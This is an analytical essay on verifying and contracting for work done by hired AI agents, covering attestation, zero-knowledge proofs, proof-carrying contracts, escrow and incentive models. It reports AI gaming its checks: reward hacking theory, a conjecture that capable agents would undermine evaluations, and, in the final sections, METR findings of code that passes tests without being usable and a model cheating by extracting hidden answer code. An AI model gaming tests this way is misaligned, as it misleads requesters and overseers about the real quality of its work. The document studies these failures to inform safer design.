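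The guardrail sits inside a wrapper program with public source code, and everything that enters or leaves the agent passes through the wrapper. When the protected part of the computer loads the wrapper, the hardware records a measurement, which is a hash of the program (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program). The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover. For each request, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and hashes the request and response together. The hardware then signs a document containing both hashes. A user can check the signature, compare the measurement with one computed from the public code, and compare the other hash with one computed from the request they sent and the response they received.

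Jin and colleagues tested the implementation by tampering with the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in 100. Verification detected every change. The trials show that the comparisons work as designed, but they do not test the hardware. The system relies on the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, to measure the program correctly and protect its keys.

Running inside the protected environment increased latency by 34 per cent on average, and producing each signed document took another tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.19 an hour to rent, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one. On a migration that pays up to $400, this would take very little from the budget for rare records, so attestation itself should barely reduce the care they receive unless the database needs a much larger machine.

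An attestation does not show how good the guardrail is. One of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, a content filter called Llama Guard 3, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe content in a set of chat messages, and 59 per cent of what it flagged was unsafe. A user could therefore receive unsafe content that the filter missed, along with a valid attestation.

A dishonest developer can also exploit the guardrail's errors, because the guardrail is public and the private agent can be designed to get past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof and still misleads its users. They warn against interpreting or advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. They advise demanding guardrails that the research community regards as best practice. This would reduce honest errors, but a dishonest developer could study those guardrails too.

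In the database example, the measured program could be the agreed migration program, and the second hash could cover the old and new databases. The requester would then know that this program produced the new database from the old one. If the measured program also ran the tests, the attestation would cover their results. However, a hired AI agent may not be a fixed program that both sides can inspect. Jin and colleagues left the developer's agent, which called an AI model on another company's computers, out of the measurement. Under the same arrangement, the attestation would not cover the provider's instructions to the model about names in unusual alphabets.

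Attestation could make the promise to keep no copies verifiable, but the system Jin and colleagues describe does not stop the developer from storing requests and responses, because they assume the developer may see them. The requester would need to encrypt the database so that only the measured program, running inside the protected environment, can read it. If that program can write the records only to the new database, the attestation is good evidence that the provider kept no copy, as long as the hardware is secure. It is no longer good evidence if the program sends difficult records to an outside model, because the model's operator could keep them.

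### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusted hardware, but the parties still have to choose the statement to prove. The provider publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the input, the output and any secret model without revealing them, and proves that a stated relation holds between them. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of knowledge about markets in which AI agents trade with each other, give a precise definition of a sound check. Let y be the delivered output and ψ the agreed acceptance condition. A cryptographic check is sound if

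Pr[the verifier accepts y, but y does not satisfy ψ]

is negligible for any provider with realistic computing power, however it chooses y and the proof.

Proofs work best for tasks such as sorting a list, where the proved relation can cover everything the requester wants. The relation requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the elements of the committed input. A proof of inference, meaning the running of a trained AI model, usually establishes only that the committed model produced this output from this input. This stops a provider from substituting a cheaper model for the one it promised, but it does not show that the output is correct or that the model suits the task. If the relation fixes the model but lets the provider choose the prompt, the proof will pass even if the prompt is careless. Sun and colleagues conclude that a proof of execution establishes conforming work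 only when the proved relation encodes the acceptance condition.

The parties to the database agreement could choose from several relations for the provider to prove. One is that it ran the agreed program on every record, and another is that the new database passes every test. A third is that every field of every old record reappears in the new database according to written conversion rules. Proving the third would catch the addresses that lost half their contents, so a check can cover some of what the requester means by care. But the parties would have to write the rules in advance. If they have not decided which of a customer's two billing addresses should come first, the relation cannot determine the order.

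None of these proofs would reveal a secret copy of the data or measure the provider's effort. Sun and colleagues found that neither the proofs of inference nor the attestation methods they reviewed provide authenticated evidence of how many resources a task used. If the agreed program is fixed, so is its computation, but the proof would not show whether the provider made a second pass over the rare records if that pass was not part of the program.

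Zero-knowledge proofs raise more concern than attestation about the resources they require, and Jin and colleagues call them prohibitive by comparison. Sun and colleagues note that the time and expense of producing a proof can prevent an honest provider from having its work accepted before the deadline. A provider on a fixed budget might therefore have less computation left for rare records after proving that the tests passed. Allen and colleagues also observe that people who work with blockchains often call a proof zero-knowledge when it is merely compact, and a compact proof need not keep the customers' data or the provider's conversion routine secret.

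### Contracts that require a proof for every action

An attestation or a proof of inference is evidence about a computation that has already run. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes checking each action before the agent takes it. The parties write a formal contract, and the hired agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, whose software both parties verify by remote attestation. The agent can affect the outside world only through tools listed in the contract, such as tools for sending documents or making payments. Each time it asks to use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract's clauses, and the Airlock performs the action only if the proof is correct. The proof can be difficult for the agent to find, but it is easy to check.

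In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The clauses limit spending to €2,000, let the family's passport go only to the consulate, and require every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists, and the Airlock refuses the booking without having to detect the conflict of interest.

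To state what the agent must prove, let s be the state of all the recorded facts that matter to the contract, and let C(s) mean that the clauses hold in that state. The agent sees only part of s, written View(s). Each tool comes with a model of its effects, and D(s, s′) means that the model allows state s′ at some point during the action. If the agent sees v, it must prove that for every s with View(s) = v and C(s),

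- at least one s′ satisfies D(s, s′), and
- every such s′ satisfies C(s′).

Without the first condition, an action that the model does not describe would pass automatically, because there would be no s′ to check. This statement does not account for the possibility that the facts change while the agent is looking for a proof.

Suppose the database contract limits spending on computation to $500, and the agent can see only that it has spent between $430 and $450. Its next job could cost up to $60. If it has spent $430, the total will stay within the limit, but if it has spent $450, the total could reach $510. The agent must allow for every possibility it cannot rule out, so it cannot prove that the job respects the limit. It could prove this for a job that costs up to $50.

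The main theorem gives four guarantees that hold however the agent behaves:

- The protection that the parties specified holds from the start of the contract until it closes.
- Payment for completion begins only if the contract's goal has been reached.
- The Airlock ends the contract early only under the agreed conditions.
- If there is a deadline, either payment or termination begins by then.

The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will finish the work. It also depends on seven assumptions:

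- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The model of each tool covers everything that can happen while the tool runs.
- The Airlock's control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses and keeps it there between the agent's actions.
- The Airlock runs as specified.
- The recorded facts correctly describe the world.
- The clauses are enough to ensure the specified protection, and the formal goal is enough to ensure the specified outcome.
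- The agent can affect the system only through the tools.

The guarantee is unusually strong because none of these assumptions concerns the agent's intentions. But the parties can prove only that the clauses ensure the protection they specified, not that they specified everything they wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could satisfy it by booking a useless trip. Citing earlier work, they also remark that an agent that optimizes within the clauses exploits exactly the differences between the clauses and the intended protection. This resembles the claim about displacement, but it is an argument, not an experimental result. They formalized the framework in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and left tests of its practical use to later work.

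A clause can be any precise statement about the recorded facts, even one that no program could decide, as long as the agent can prove that its action complies with the clause. For judgements that no formula captures, the parties appoint an expert, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and accept its recorded verdict. In the travel example, the expert rates the hotels from photographs and reviews. The Airlock keeps the first verdict, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one. But Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write a hotel's description to win a good rating without improving the hotel. If an expert rated a sample of converted addresses, the database provider could similarly work on whatever raises the rating.

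A proof-carrying contract could prevent secret copies if the Airlock held the database and a clause let the records go only to the new system. If the agent used an AI model on an outside computer, that computer's operator would also see the records, so the parties would have to decide whether to allow that. The contract could enforce only some warnings. It could make payment depend on the agent having reported every failed test, because failed tests are recorded, but not on its having reported a problem that only it has noticed.

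Once the agent proves that it has reached the goal, it can collect the escrow without the requester's approval. This protects the provider from a requester that refuses to pay for good work, but it also prevents the requester from withholding payment over defects that the goal does not mention.

### Payment protocols and escrow

Some payment systems for AI agents do not check the work. Google's AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, uses signed mandates to show that an agent has authority to make a purchase. Coinbase's x402 lets a program pay for a web service at a posted price. Both can establish that the payer authorized a payment on particular terms, but neither tests whether the delivered work meets the requirements of the task. A payment protocol does not need to do this, but a requester who wants evidence of good work has to get it elsewhere.

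Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for trade between agents, including AP2 and x402, and asked whether each has a sound way to accept work. None has full support for sound acceptance, which would have to rest on standard assumptions about cryptography and the underlying blockchain. Seven have restricted support, which can depend on conditions such as an accurate evaluator or secure hardware. The other five, which mainly register agents or transfer money, have no support. Sun and colleagues selected the systems deliberately, so these numbers do not describe the whole market. Restricted support may be enough for parties willing to trust the evaluator or the hardware.

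A system can have a sound check and still pay for bad work if the payment does not depend on the check. To study such failures, Sun and colleagues ran a simulated agreement in which a requester puts 10 units of money in escrow and a provider has to sort a list. For tasks that need judgement, they replaced sorting with outputs that they had labelled as conforming or not, and assigned the evaluator's verdicts separately. They combined:

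- 15 conditions, consisting of one honest run and 14 scripted faults, such as a wrong output, a false approval, a silent evaluator or a receipt for a different task;
- 8 configurations, which varied whether the design released payment on authorization alone or also required an evaluator's receipt, whether the task was objective or needed judgement, and whether verification and payment took place in the same system;
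- 7 policies, consisting of a baseline and six selections of repairs, such as making the payment step check the receipt or letting the provider call the verifier itself.

This makes 15 × 8 × 7 = 840 executions. Across the eight configurations, Sun and colleagues assessed 68 requirements. In their terms, a "hole" is a missing guarantee, and a "break" is valid evidence that a later step ignores.

| Assessment | Baseline | All repairs |
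|---|---|---|
| Requirement preserved | 9 | 16 |
| Not established | 38 | 40 |
| Hole | 18 | 12 |
| Break | 3 | 0 |

The repairs removed every break but left most requirements without sufficient support. In the baseline for objective tasks, for instance, 7 of the 11 conditions with correct work ended without a usable receipt. Letting the provider call the verifier after silence or a contestable rejection reduced this to 5. In those 5, the work was approved but the receipt was defective, which did not trigger the repair.

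The providers in these runs followed a script and did not choose how to divide their effort. The 840 executions can therefore reveal faults in the steps from checking to payment, but they cannot show whether checking some terms would make a provider do worse on the unchecked ones.

Sun and colleagues also tested a working escrow contract based on ERC-8183, a draft standard for agent commerce on the Ethereum blockchain. The task was to compute the hash of a document. With an evaluator that could approve or reject anything, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones, because the scripted cases included false approvals, false rejections and silence. When the evaluator had to recompute the hash, the escrow paid for none of the wrong submissions. When the provider could also start this check, the escrow paid for all 16 correct ones.

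Even this simple check used 3 to 21 times as much paid computation on the blockchain as an ordinary approval. Running a migration's whole test suite there would probably be impractical, so the escrow would need a proof, an attestation or an oracle's report of the results.

### Missing terms, proxies and ignored evidence

The acceptance rule for the database may omit a term, such as the promise to warn of problems that no test reveals. It may also cover a term only through a proxy, as when an AI model's rating of a few addresses is used to judge care with all of them. Even if the rule covers a term well, payment may not depend on the evidence. For example, an escrow might hold a valid attestation that the tests failed and still pay because the requester's program had signed an authorization.

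An AI model's verdict can be a poor proxy. Sun and colleagues asked 14 models to judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. The researchers counted 48 as good enough and 72 as not. A small model, Qwen3.5 2B, approved 57 of the 72 weaker answers and failed to approve 4 of the 48 good ones. The larger 9B version approved only 19 of the weaker answers but failed to approve 19 of the good ones. Adding evaluators did not necessarily help. When two models both had to approve, they accepted 17 weaker answers, but adding a third and deciding by majority raised this to 34. Human ratings of helpfulness are not a contractual standard, so these figures do not give error rates for real agreements, but they show how much a verdict can depend on the choice of evaluator.

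Missing terms allow displacement. Proxies can too, if improving the rating takes effort away from parts of the work that the rating misses. Proxies also allow misdirection, because the provider can work on the rating instead of the addresses.

If the payment step ignores the test results, the provider gets paid whether or not the tests pass, so the acceptance rule gives it no reason to move effort from rare records to the tests. Poor work on either is then residual defection. Only missing terms and proxies can divert effort through the acceptance rule. Making payment depend on the test results is still a sensible repair, but it creates an incentive that could draw effort away from the rare records. If the payment step ignores the evidence on one term but enforces the others, the ignored term becomes a missing term in practice.

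The hired agent might damage just as many rare addresses under a flat fee, so a gap in coverage is not yet evidence of displacement. Payment records would not settle the question because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a ledger can contain the same record of approval for good work and bad. They also searched 219 feedback documents from a public registry of AI agents and found no task or job identifier in any of the places they checked, so it would be hard to link even an honest complaint to a particular job.

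The table shows what each kind of check could establish about the six terms of the database agreement if the check's assumptions hold. A receipt here means evidence that one of the other checks produces and the escrow verifies before it pays.

| Term | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Proof-carrying contract | Automatic escrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery by Friday | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes | Yes |
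| Tests passed | If the measured program runs them | If the relation includes them | As part of the goal | With a receipt |
| Identity of the program | Yes | Yes, for a committed program | For the Airlock, not the agent inside it | With a receipt |
| Care with rare records | Only that an agreed checker ran | Only written conversion rules | Written rules or an expert's verdict | Only through a receipt or an evaluator's verdict |
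| No secret copies | If only the measured program can read the data and it cannot send them elsewhere | No | If the Airlock holds the data and controls every way out | Only with a receipt |
| Warning of problems | No | No | Only problems in the recorded facts | No |

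## Whether the model fits AI agents

Gaps in these checks' coverage lead to displacement only if an AI agent resembles the provider in Holmström and Milgrom's model. That provider bears a cost for its effort, divides the effort among competing terms, responds to rewards, and does some work without pay. It does not need to dislike risk, since the home contractor neglects care even when its risk aversion, r, is zero.

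### What counts as effort

The operator of an AI agent, not the agent itself, pays for its computation and usually decides how much it may use. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the work, and notes that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. In the database example, "the provider" similarly covers both the hired agent and the firm that runs it.

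The most concrete account of effort comes from Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. Their provider chooses which AI model to run and how many tokens to spend (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process and that AI companies charge for). The requester sees only the quality of the result,

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where x is the number of tokens, M is the highest quality the model can reach, and k is how quickly it gets there. The provider receives a share α of the value of q and pays c per token. Neither party is risk-averse. The provider can economise by using fewer tokens or by switching to a cheaper model, and it switches abruptly once its share falls below a threshold. Attestation could rule out the switch but would not reveal the number of tokens.

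Time constrains programs less than it constrains people, because an operator can run many copies at once, though some steps have to wait for others. But an AI model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* gives this limit as one reason a supervising agent does not know everything its subordinates have seen. The limit can also make the terms of an agreement compete for space. If error messages from failed tests fill the hired agent's context, less room remains for instructions about unusual addresses, however much money the operator has.

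During training, it is the developer who divides a resource. That resource is the pressure training puts on the model to do whatever earns reward, and the effort on a term is its share of that pressure. If the two terms are passing tests and being careful, they compete when training the model to pass tests makes it less careful, and help each other when it makes the model more careful.

### When terms compete for computation

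Sreenivas and Larson's quality curve extends to two terms. Suppose the quality of both the tests and care is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the number of tokens, in millions, used on that term, and a million tokens cost $1. Suppose also that even under a flat fee, the provider acts as though full quality on each term were worth $10 to it, so it uses 2.3 million tokens on each. A $30 incentive for the tests raises their share to 3.7 million tokens but leaves care at 2.3 million, because the provider can buy more tokens at the same price.

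The result changes if the provider can use only 5 million tokens in total. This is enough under the flat fee, when it needs 4.6 million. With the incentive it would use 6 million without the limit, so it now uses 3.2 million on the tests and only 1.8 million on care. Displacement is then 0.5 million tokens of care, and it disappears if the operator raises the limit to 6 million.

Computation is often cheap compared with the fee. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 AI models eight kinds of task that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or decoding letters. The two most accurate models cost less than $0.25 on average for 20 attempts at a task. A person in an online experiment would typically earn at least that much for each correct answer.

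When computation is cheap, the terms of an agreement no longer compete with each other, but the work may still be careless. If a second look at every rare record costs $10 and nobody pays for it, an operator that cares only about profit will skip it under any contract, and that neglect counts as residual defection.

More computation may also fail to improve the balance between terms. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, a larger budget lets an agent produce more but does not change which mixes of qualities a designer can get by choosing the agent's rewards.

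### Agents that calculate and agents with habits

Some agents may compare payoffs each time they act, while others act from habits shaped by past rewards. An escrow can immediately change the behaviour of an agent that compares payoffs. An agent that acts from habit would take the same care under any payment rule until its developer retrained it or its operator changed its settings.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game to test how closely AI agents follow their own payoffs. In one version, an agent could take a sure reward of 0.35 or pay a cost k to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. If it paid, the team succeeded and the agent received a share α of a team reward of 1. Paying benefited the agent only if α was above 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when α was just below this level and always paid when it was just above. Claude Fable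 5 paid in 97.9 per cent of the cases where paying left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent, even though both understood the payoffs.

This behaviour resembles the willing effort in the 1991 model, but it depended on the setting. In a version where the other agent did not follow a script, Fable 5 paid in 55.6 per cent of episodes when paying was free and in none when it cost 0.40. The game also has no unchecked term competing with a checked one, so it tests whether agents respond to payoffs, not whether enforcing one term draws effort away from another.

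Promising a model money is a weaker test. Belotti and colleagues found that such promises had no detectable effect on accuracy, but they never paid any money. The models also had little room to try harder, because the researchers had already set reasoning effort to high where they could and capped each answer at 2,048 tokens. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), an offer of money slightly lowered the performance of a small model, Mistral 7B, which also used about 3 per cent fewer tokens.

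An operator may respond to money even if its AI model does not. The operator can respond to a strict acceptance rule by telling the agent to concentrate on the tests, or by reserving the expensive model for them. An experiment that changes only what the model reads about its pay would miss this shift of effort toward the tests.

Past rewards can also lead an agent to stop taking an unrewarded step. Malenfant automatically rewrote the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score in the game. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the rate at which agents paid to uncover the hazard fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The most attractive option in these games was always the hazardous one, and the new instructions exploited this pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent in one version and to zero in another. This is closer to misdirection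 than to displacement, because the agents earned the score in another way, which worked only while the pattern held.

### Breaches that take little effort

Deleting a copy of the database takes almost no computation, so it does not compete with work on the tests. If a secret copy is worth $20 to the operator and nothing else deters the operator from keeping it, the operator will keep it whatever the escrow enforces, and the breach is residual defection.

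Enforcing the verifiable terms could still make secret copies more common if providers have to recover the cost of compliance. Suppose the usual fee is $100, the work costs $90, and the new attestations and proofs cost $15. An honest provider would lose $5, so it would turn the job down. A provider that secretly sells a copy of the data for $20 would make $15. If the fee stays at $100, only providers that sell copies will accept, so the breach becomes more common even if no provider changes its conduct. Providers that would break a promise to avoid a loss might also start selling copies. A fee of $105 would let an honest provider break even.

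Sreenivas and Larson's model contains a similar fixed cost, because some AI models use many tokens before they produce anything of value. For a given AI model, this cost does not change how many further tokens the provider chooses to use, but it raises the share of the value that the provider needs to break even. A fixed cost of compliance should likewise make the job less profitable without changing the level of care.

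A copy of the old records can also help the provider meet a checked term. A provider that expects to try the tests many times may keep one so that it can rerun the migration, and stricter tests would make the copy more useful. A warning about a suspicious record also takes few tokens to write, but the requester might respond by pausing the job, and the provider could then miss the Friday deadline and lose its whole fee. Strict enforcement of the deadline would therefore discourage warnings even if writing them took no computation.

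### From contracts to reward functions

The multitask model entered research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, before agents could make agreements with one another. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared a contract with a reward function, the rule that assigns a numerical score to an AI system's behaviour. Developers cannot specify everything they want, just as parties cannot write a complete contract. For example, the task of fetching coffee also includes not hurting anyone on the way. Citing Holmström and Milgrom, they suggested that a self-driving car might need a weaker reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for cooperative driving could have its full effect. In some cases, designers should not reward an easily measured outcome at all.

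They also pointed out that human workers have interests of their own, whereas a designer gives an AI system its goal. A conflict with an AI system therefore arises only when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. This difference matters less for the database agreement, because the hired agent's operator is another firm with its own interests. The agreement is therefore more like an ordinary contract than like reward design.

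Human contracts also rely on implied terms. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path because law and custom would penalise her for breaking it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such incentive. Evidence from workers may therefore understate how much an AI agent would neglect unchecked terms, unless its training has given it similar habits or its operator expects to face the same penalties.

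*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the idea mathematically. A person values L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Once the robot reaches the limit of what is possible, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum.

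One of their examples is a service that recommends content, whose designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and the system maximises the sum of the first two. Those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. This is a fall from 16 if the four attributes started at 1, 1, 7 and 7, but a rise from 8 if they all started at 2. The designer can therefore end up better off even when the attributes omitted from the system's objective fall to zero.

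Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation must eventually push the total value below any chosen level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition limits how far the result applies to a single job, because a careless provider can ruin no more than the 1,000 rare records. The theorem also measures harm from the starting state, so it does not establish displacement. They also show that the person can gain if the robot leaves omitted attributes unchanged, or if the person updates the objective often enough.

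The law article *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model as a formal statement of the conflict between designers and AI systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates reward specification to Holmström and Milgrom's work. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an agent that divides a fixed capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task. This model assumes that more of one thing means less of another, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's does at the limit.

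### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang argue that any optimised AI agent will neglect qualities that its evaluation does not cover. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
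- The agent's resources are finite.
- An agent that can combine tools creates extra dimensions of quality, such as whether it uses one tool's output correctly as input to another.

Let w be the value of a dimension to the requester and r the reward that the evaluation gives for it if it is checked. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The remainder, 1 − λ, reflects goals the agent has absorbed from the requester. The agent's effective weight is then λr + (1 − λ)w on a checked dimension and (1 − λ)w on an unchecked one. Each dimension has diminishing returns to effort.

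Under Proposition 1, the agent never puts more effort into an unchecked dimension than the ideal division would, and it puts in less if every dimension receives some effort, so the requester gets less value. Suppose tests and care are equally valuable, with w = 1 for both, and quality is the square root of effort. If r is 1 for the tests and λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for the tests and 0.5 for care. The agent then puts 80 per cent of its budget into the tests and 20 per cent into care, while the ideal is half each.

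The distortion index of a dimension is its effective weight divided by w. In this example, it is 1 for the tests and 0.5 for care. Developers can inspect the reward model that scores an AI system's output, so Wang and Huang propose calculating the index before deployment and then monitoring the dimensions with the lowest values. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) adapts this proposal with a different formula, which measures how well a set of test questions covers each quality.

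According to the paper, a checked dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. This is incorrect for a fixed budget, because only the relative weights matter. If r for the tests falls to 0.5, their index is 0.75, but the agent still puts 69 per cent of its budget into them. The dividing line in this case is about 0.64, not 1. The index can still be useful for comparing dimensions.

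A larger difficulty is that Proposition 1 compares the agent's effort with the ideal, not with its effort without a check. The two benchmarks coincide only because the model rules out residual defection. Suppose instead that each unit of computation lowers the agent's utility and the agent can stop whenever it likes. With λ still at 0.5, it puts a quarter of the ideal effort into care whether or not anyone enforces the tests. Care still falls short of the ideal, as in Proposition 1, but all of the shortfall is residual defection.

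The model also combines the two meanings of effort. Its budget is the computation an agent uses while working, but many of the rewards it describes come from training. Wang and Huang reply that an agent need only behave as if it maximised these rewards, and they suggest ways to test this.

### Whether coverage falls toward zero

Wang and Huang also claim that evaluation covers a shrinking share of quality as agents gain tools. An agent with T tools has at least

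T + βT(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality, where β is the share of pairs of tools that interact. If β is 0.2, ten tools give 19 dimensions, 100 tools give 1,090, and 1,000 tools give 100,900. Suppose developers can afford two checks per tool. They can cover everything with ten tools, but only 18 per cent with 100 tools and 2 per cent with 1,000. Coverage approaches zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang consider this the normal case but do not measure it.

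Lower coverage does not necessarily increase distortion. In the example with equal values, λ = 0.5 and r = 1, each unchecked dimension receives 64 per cent of its ideal effort with 100 tools and 94 per cent with 1,000. In the larger system, so few dimensions carry a reward that they draw little effort from the rest. The paper's claim that the problem grows without bound needs a further assumption, for example that the reward for each checked dimension rises as coverage falls. This could happen if a requester made the whole fee depend on the few terms it could check.

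The share covered also depends on how the analyst counts terms. The database agreement has six terms, three of them easy to check, so coverage is 50 per cent. Splitting care into ten terms, one for each kind of unusual record, would reduce coverage to 20 per cent without changing the work. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number of dimensions is subjective and argue that their result needs only some dimension to be unchecked. That supports Proposition 1, but it does not make the coverage ratio a measure of risk. They also accept that effort on checked dimensions can benefit related unchecked ones, and expect this to reduce the distortion but not remove it.

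Wang and Huang conjecture that agents above some level of capability would spend resources on weakening the evaluation itself. A less capable agent gains more from doing the work, but as returns to the work diminish, interfering with the evaluation may become more attractive. They state that their proof is incomplete. The conjecture is more plausible when the evaluator is an AI, which a complicated answer might confuse, than when the evaluation relies on a sound cryptographic proof.

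### Predictions that differ

An alternative to the displacement view is that checks stop some bad performance and simply leave the remainder where it was. Both views predict that most defection will be in unchecked terms once the checked ones are secure. They differ about what happens when someone changes the enforcement or the resources:

| Change | If enforcement displaces care | If checks only leave a remainder |
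|---|---|---|
| Payment begins to depend on the tests | More damaged rare records | No more damaged records than before |
| The tests become harder to pass | Damage increases further | No change |
| The operator provides ample computation | The extra damage caused by enforcement shrinks | There is no extra damage to remove |
| The requester covers the cost of compliance | Fewer secret copies, if that cost had encouraged them | No change |
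| A developer rewards test results in training | Less care, even in jobs without enforcement | The same care as without that reward |

Whether extra computation ends displacement depends on which version of the displacement view is right. Under the token prices in the earlier example, displacement ends once the provider has tokens to spare. In Wang and Huang's model with square-root returns, care receives 20 per cent of any budget instead of half, so extra computation never removes the shortfall.

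A test that changes only the payment could miss displacement that training has already caused. To detect it, researchers would need to compare copies of the same model trained with and without rewards for the checked term. They would also need to let operators choose the token budget and instructions under each payment rule, since the operator may be the only part of the provider that responds to payment.

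## What AI systems do when only part of the work is checked

Most experiments on AI systems from 2025 and 2026 keep a check in place and examine the work behind a good result. They can show how much of the unchecked work is poor, or how often a system passes the check without doing the work. To detect displacement, researchers also have to change the enforcement and see whether the unchecked work gets worse. Some training studies come close by comparing a model before and after it learns from a checkable reward, as do simulated markets in which researchers change what the rules enforce.

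### Code that passes its tests

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, tested an agent built on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR gave the agent 18 requests for changes to two open-source software projects and told it to complete each one fully. METR then ran tests that the projects' developers had written for their own solutions and that the agent had not seen. The agent passed them in 38 per cent of runs, but none of the 15 submissions that METR reviewed by hand was ready to use.

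| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers took on average for the whole task. Both projects are large and have strict standards, so a smaller project might have accepted some of the work as it was.

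The submissions that passed the tests did not have worse documentation, as would be expected if passing had taken effort away from it. But four submissions are too few to rule that out, and a run that went well might have produced both better code and better documentation. The agent also had no incentive to favor the tests, since it could not see them and nobody paid it for passing. Within this job, the poor documentation is therefore residual defection. Earlier training on tests might have made the model careless about documentation, but a study of one model cannot show that.

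METR (2026) published a larger comparison in March using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems graded automatically by running tests. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for three of the software projects in the collection. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for disagreement among reviewers. A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50 per cent.

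Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some broke other code or did not solve the problem, so the tests were an imperfect measure of whether the code worked. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover at all. METR had told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, so the true rejection rate could be higher. But the models had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later models may do better.

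Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers write them to check one specific change, not to accept every valid solution. This seems to have mattered little in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the grader had rejected a valid solution.

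Across successive models, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rates. If the gap is real, developers may have been training their models to pass tests at the expense of other qualities, or those qualities may just be harder to learn. But the gap is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available when they came out.

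### Passing without doing the work

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but could not settle on a score because the model cheated so often. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment, or used strategies the task did not allow, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

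METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

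A requester that relied on the raw test results would therefore have overestimated this model's time horizon more than twentyfold, if METR's usual estimate is roughly right. This is misdirection because the model raised its measured result without doing the work the tests were meant to measure. The evaluation does not show whether the model also neglected other parts of the tasks, or whether it would have worked differently without the tests.

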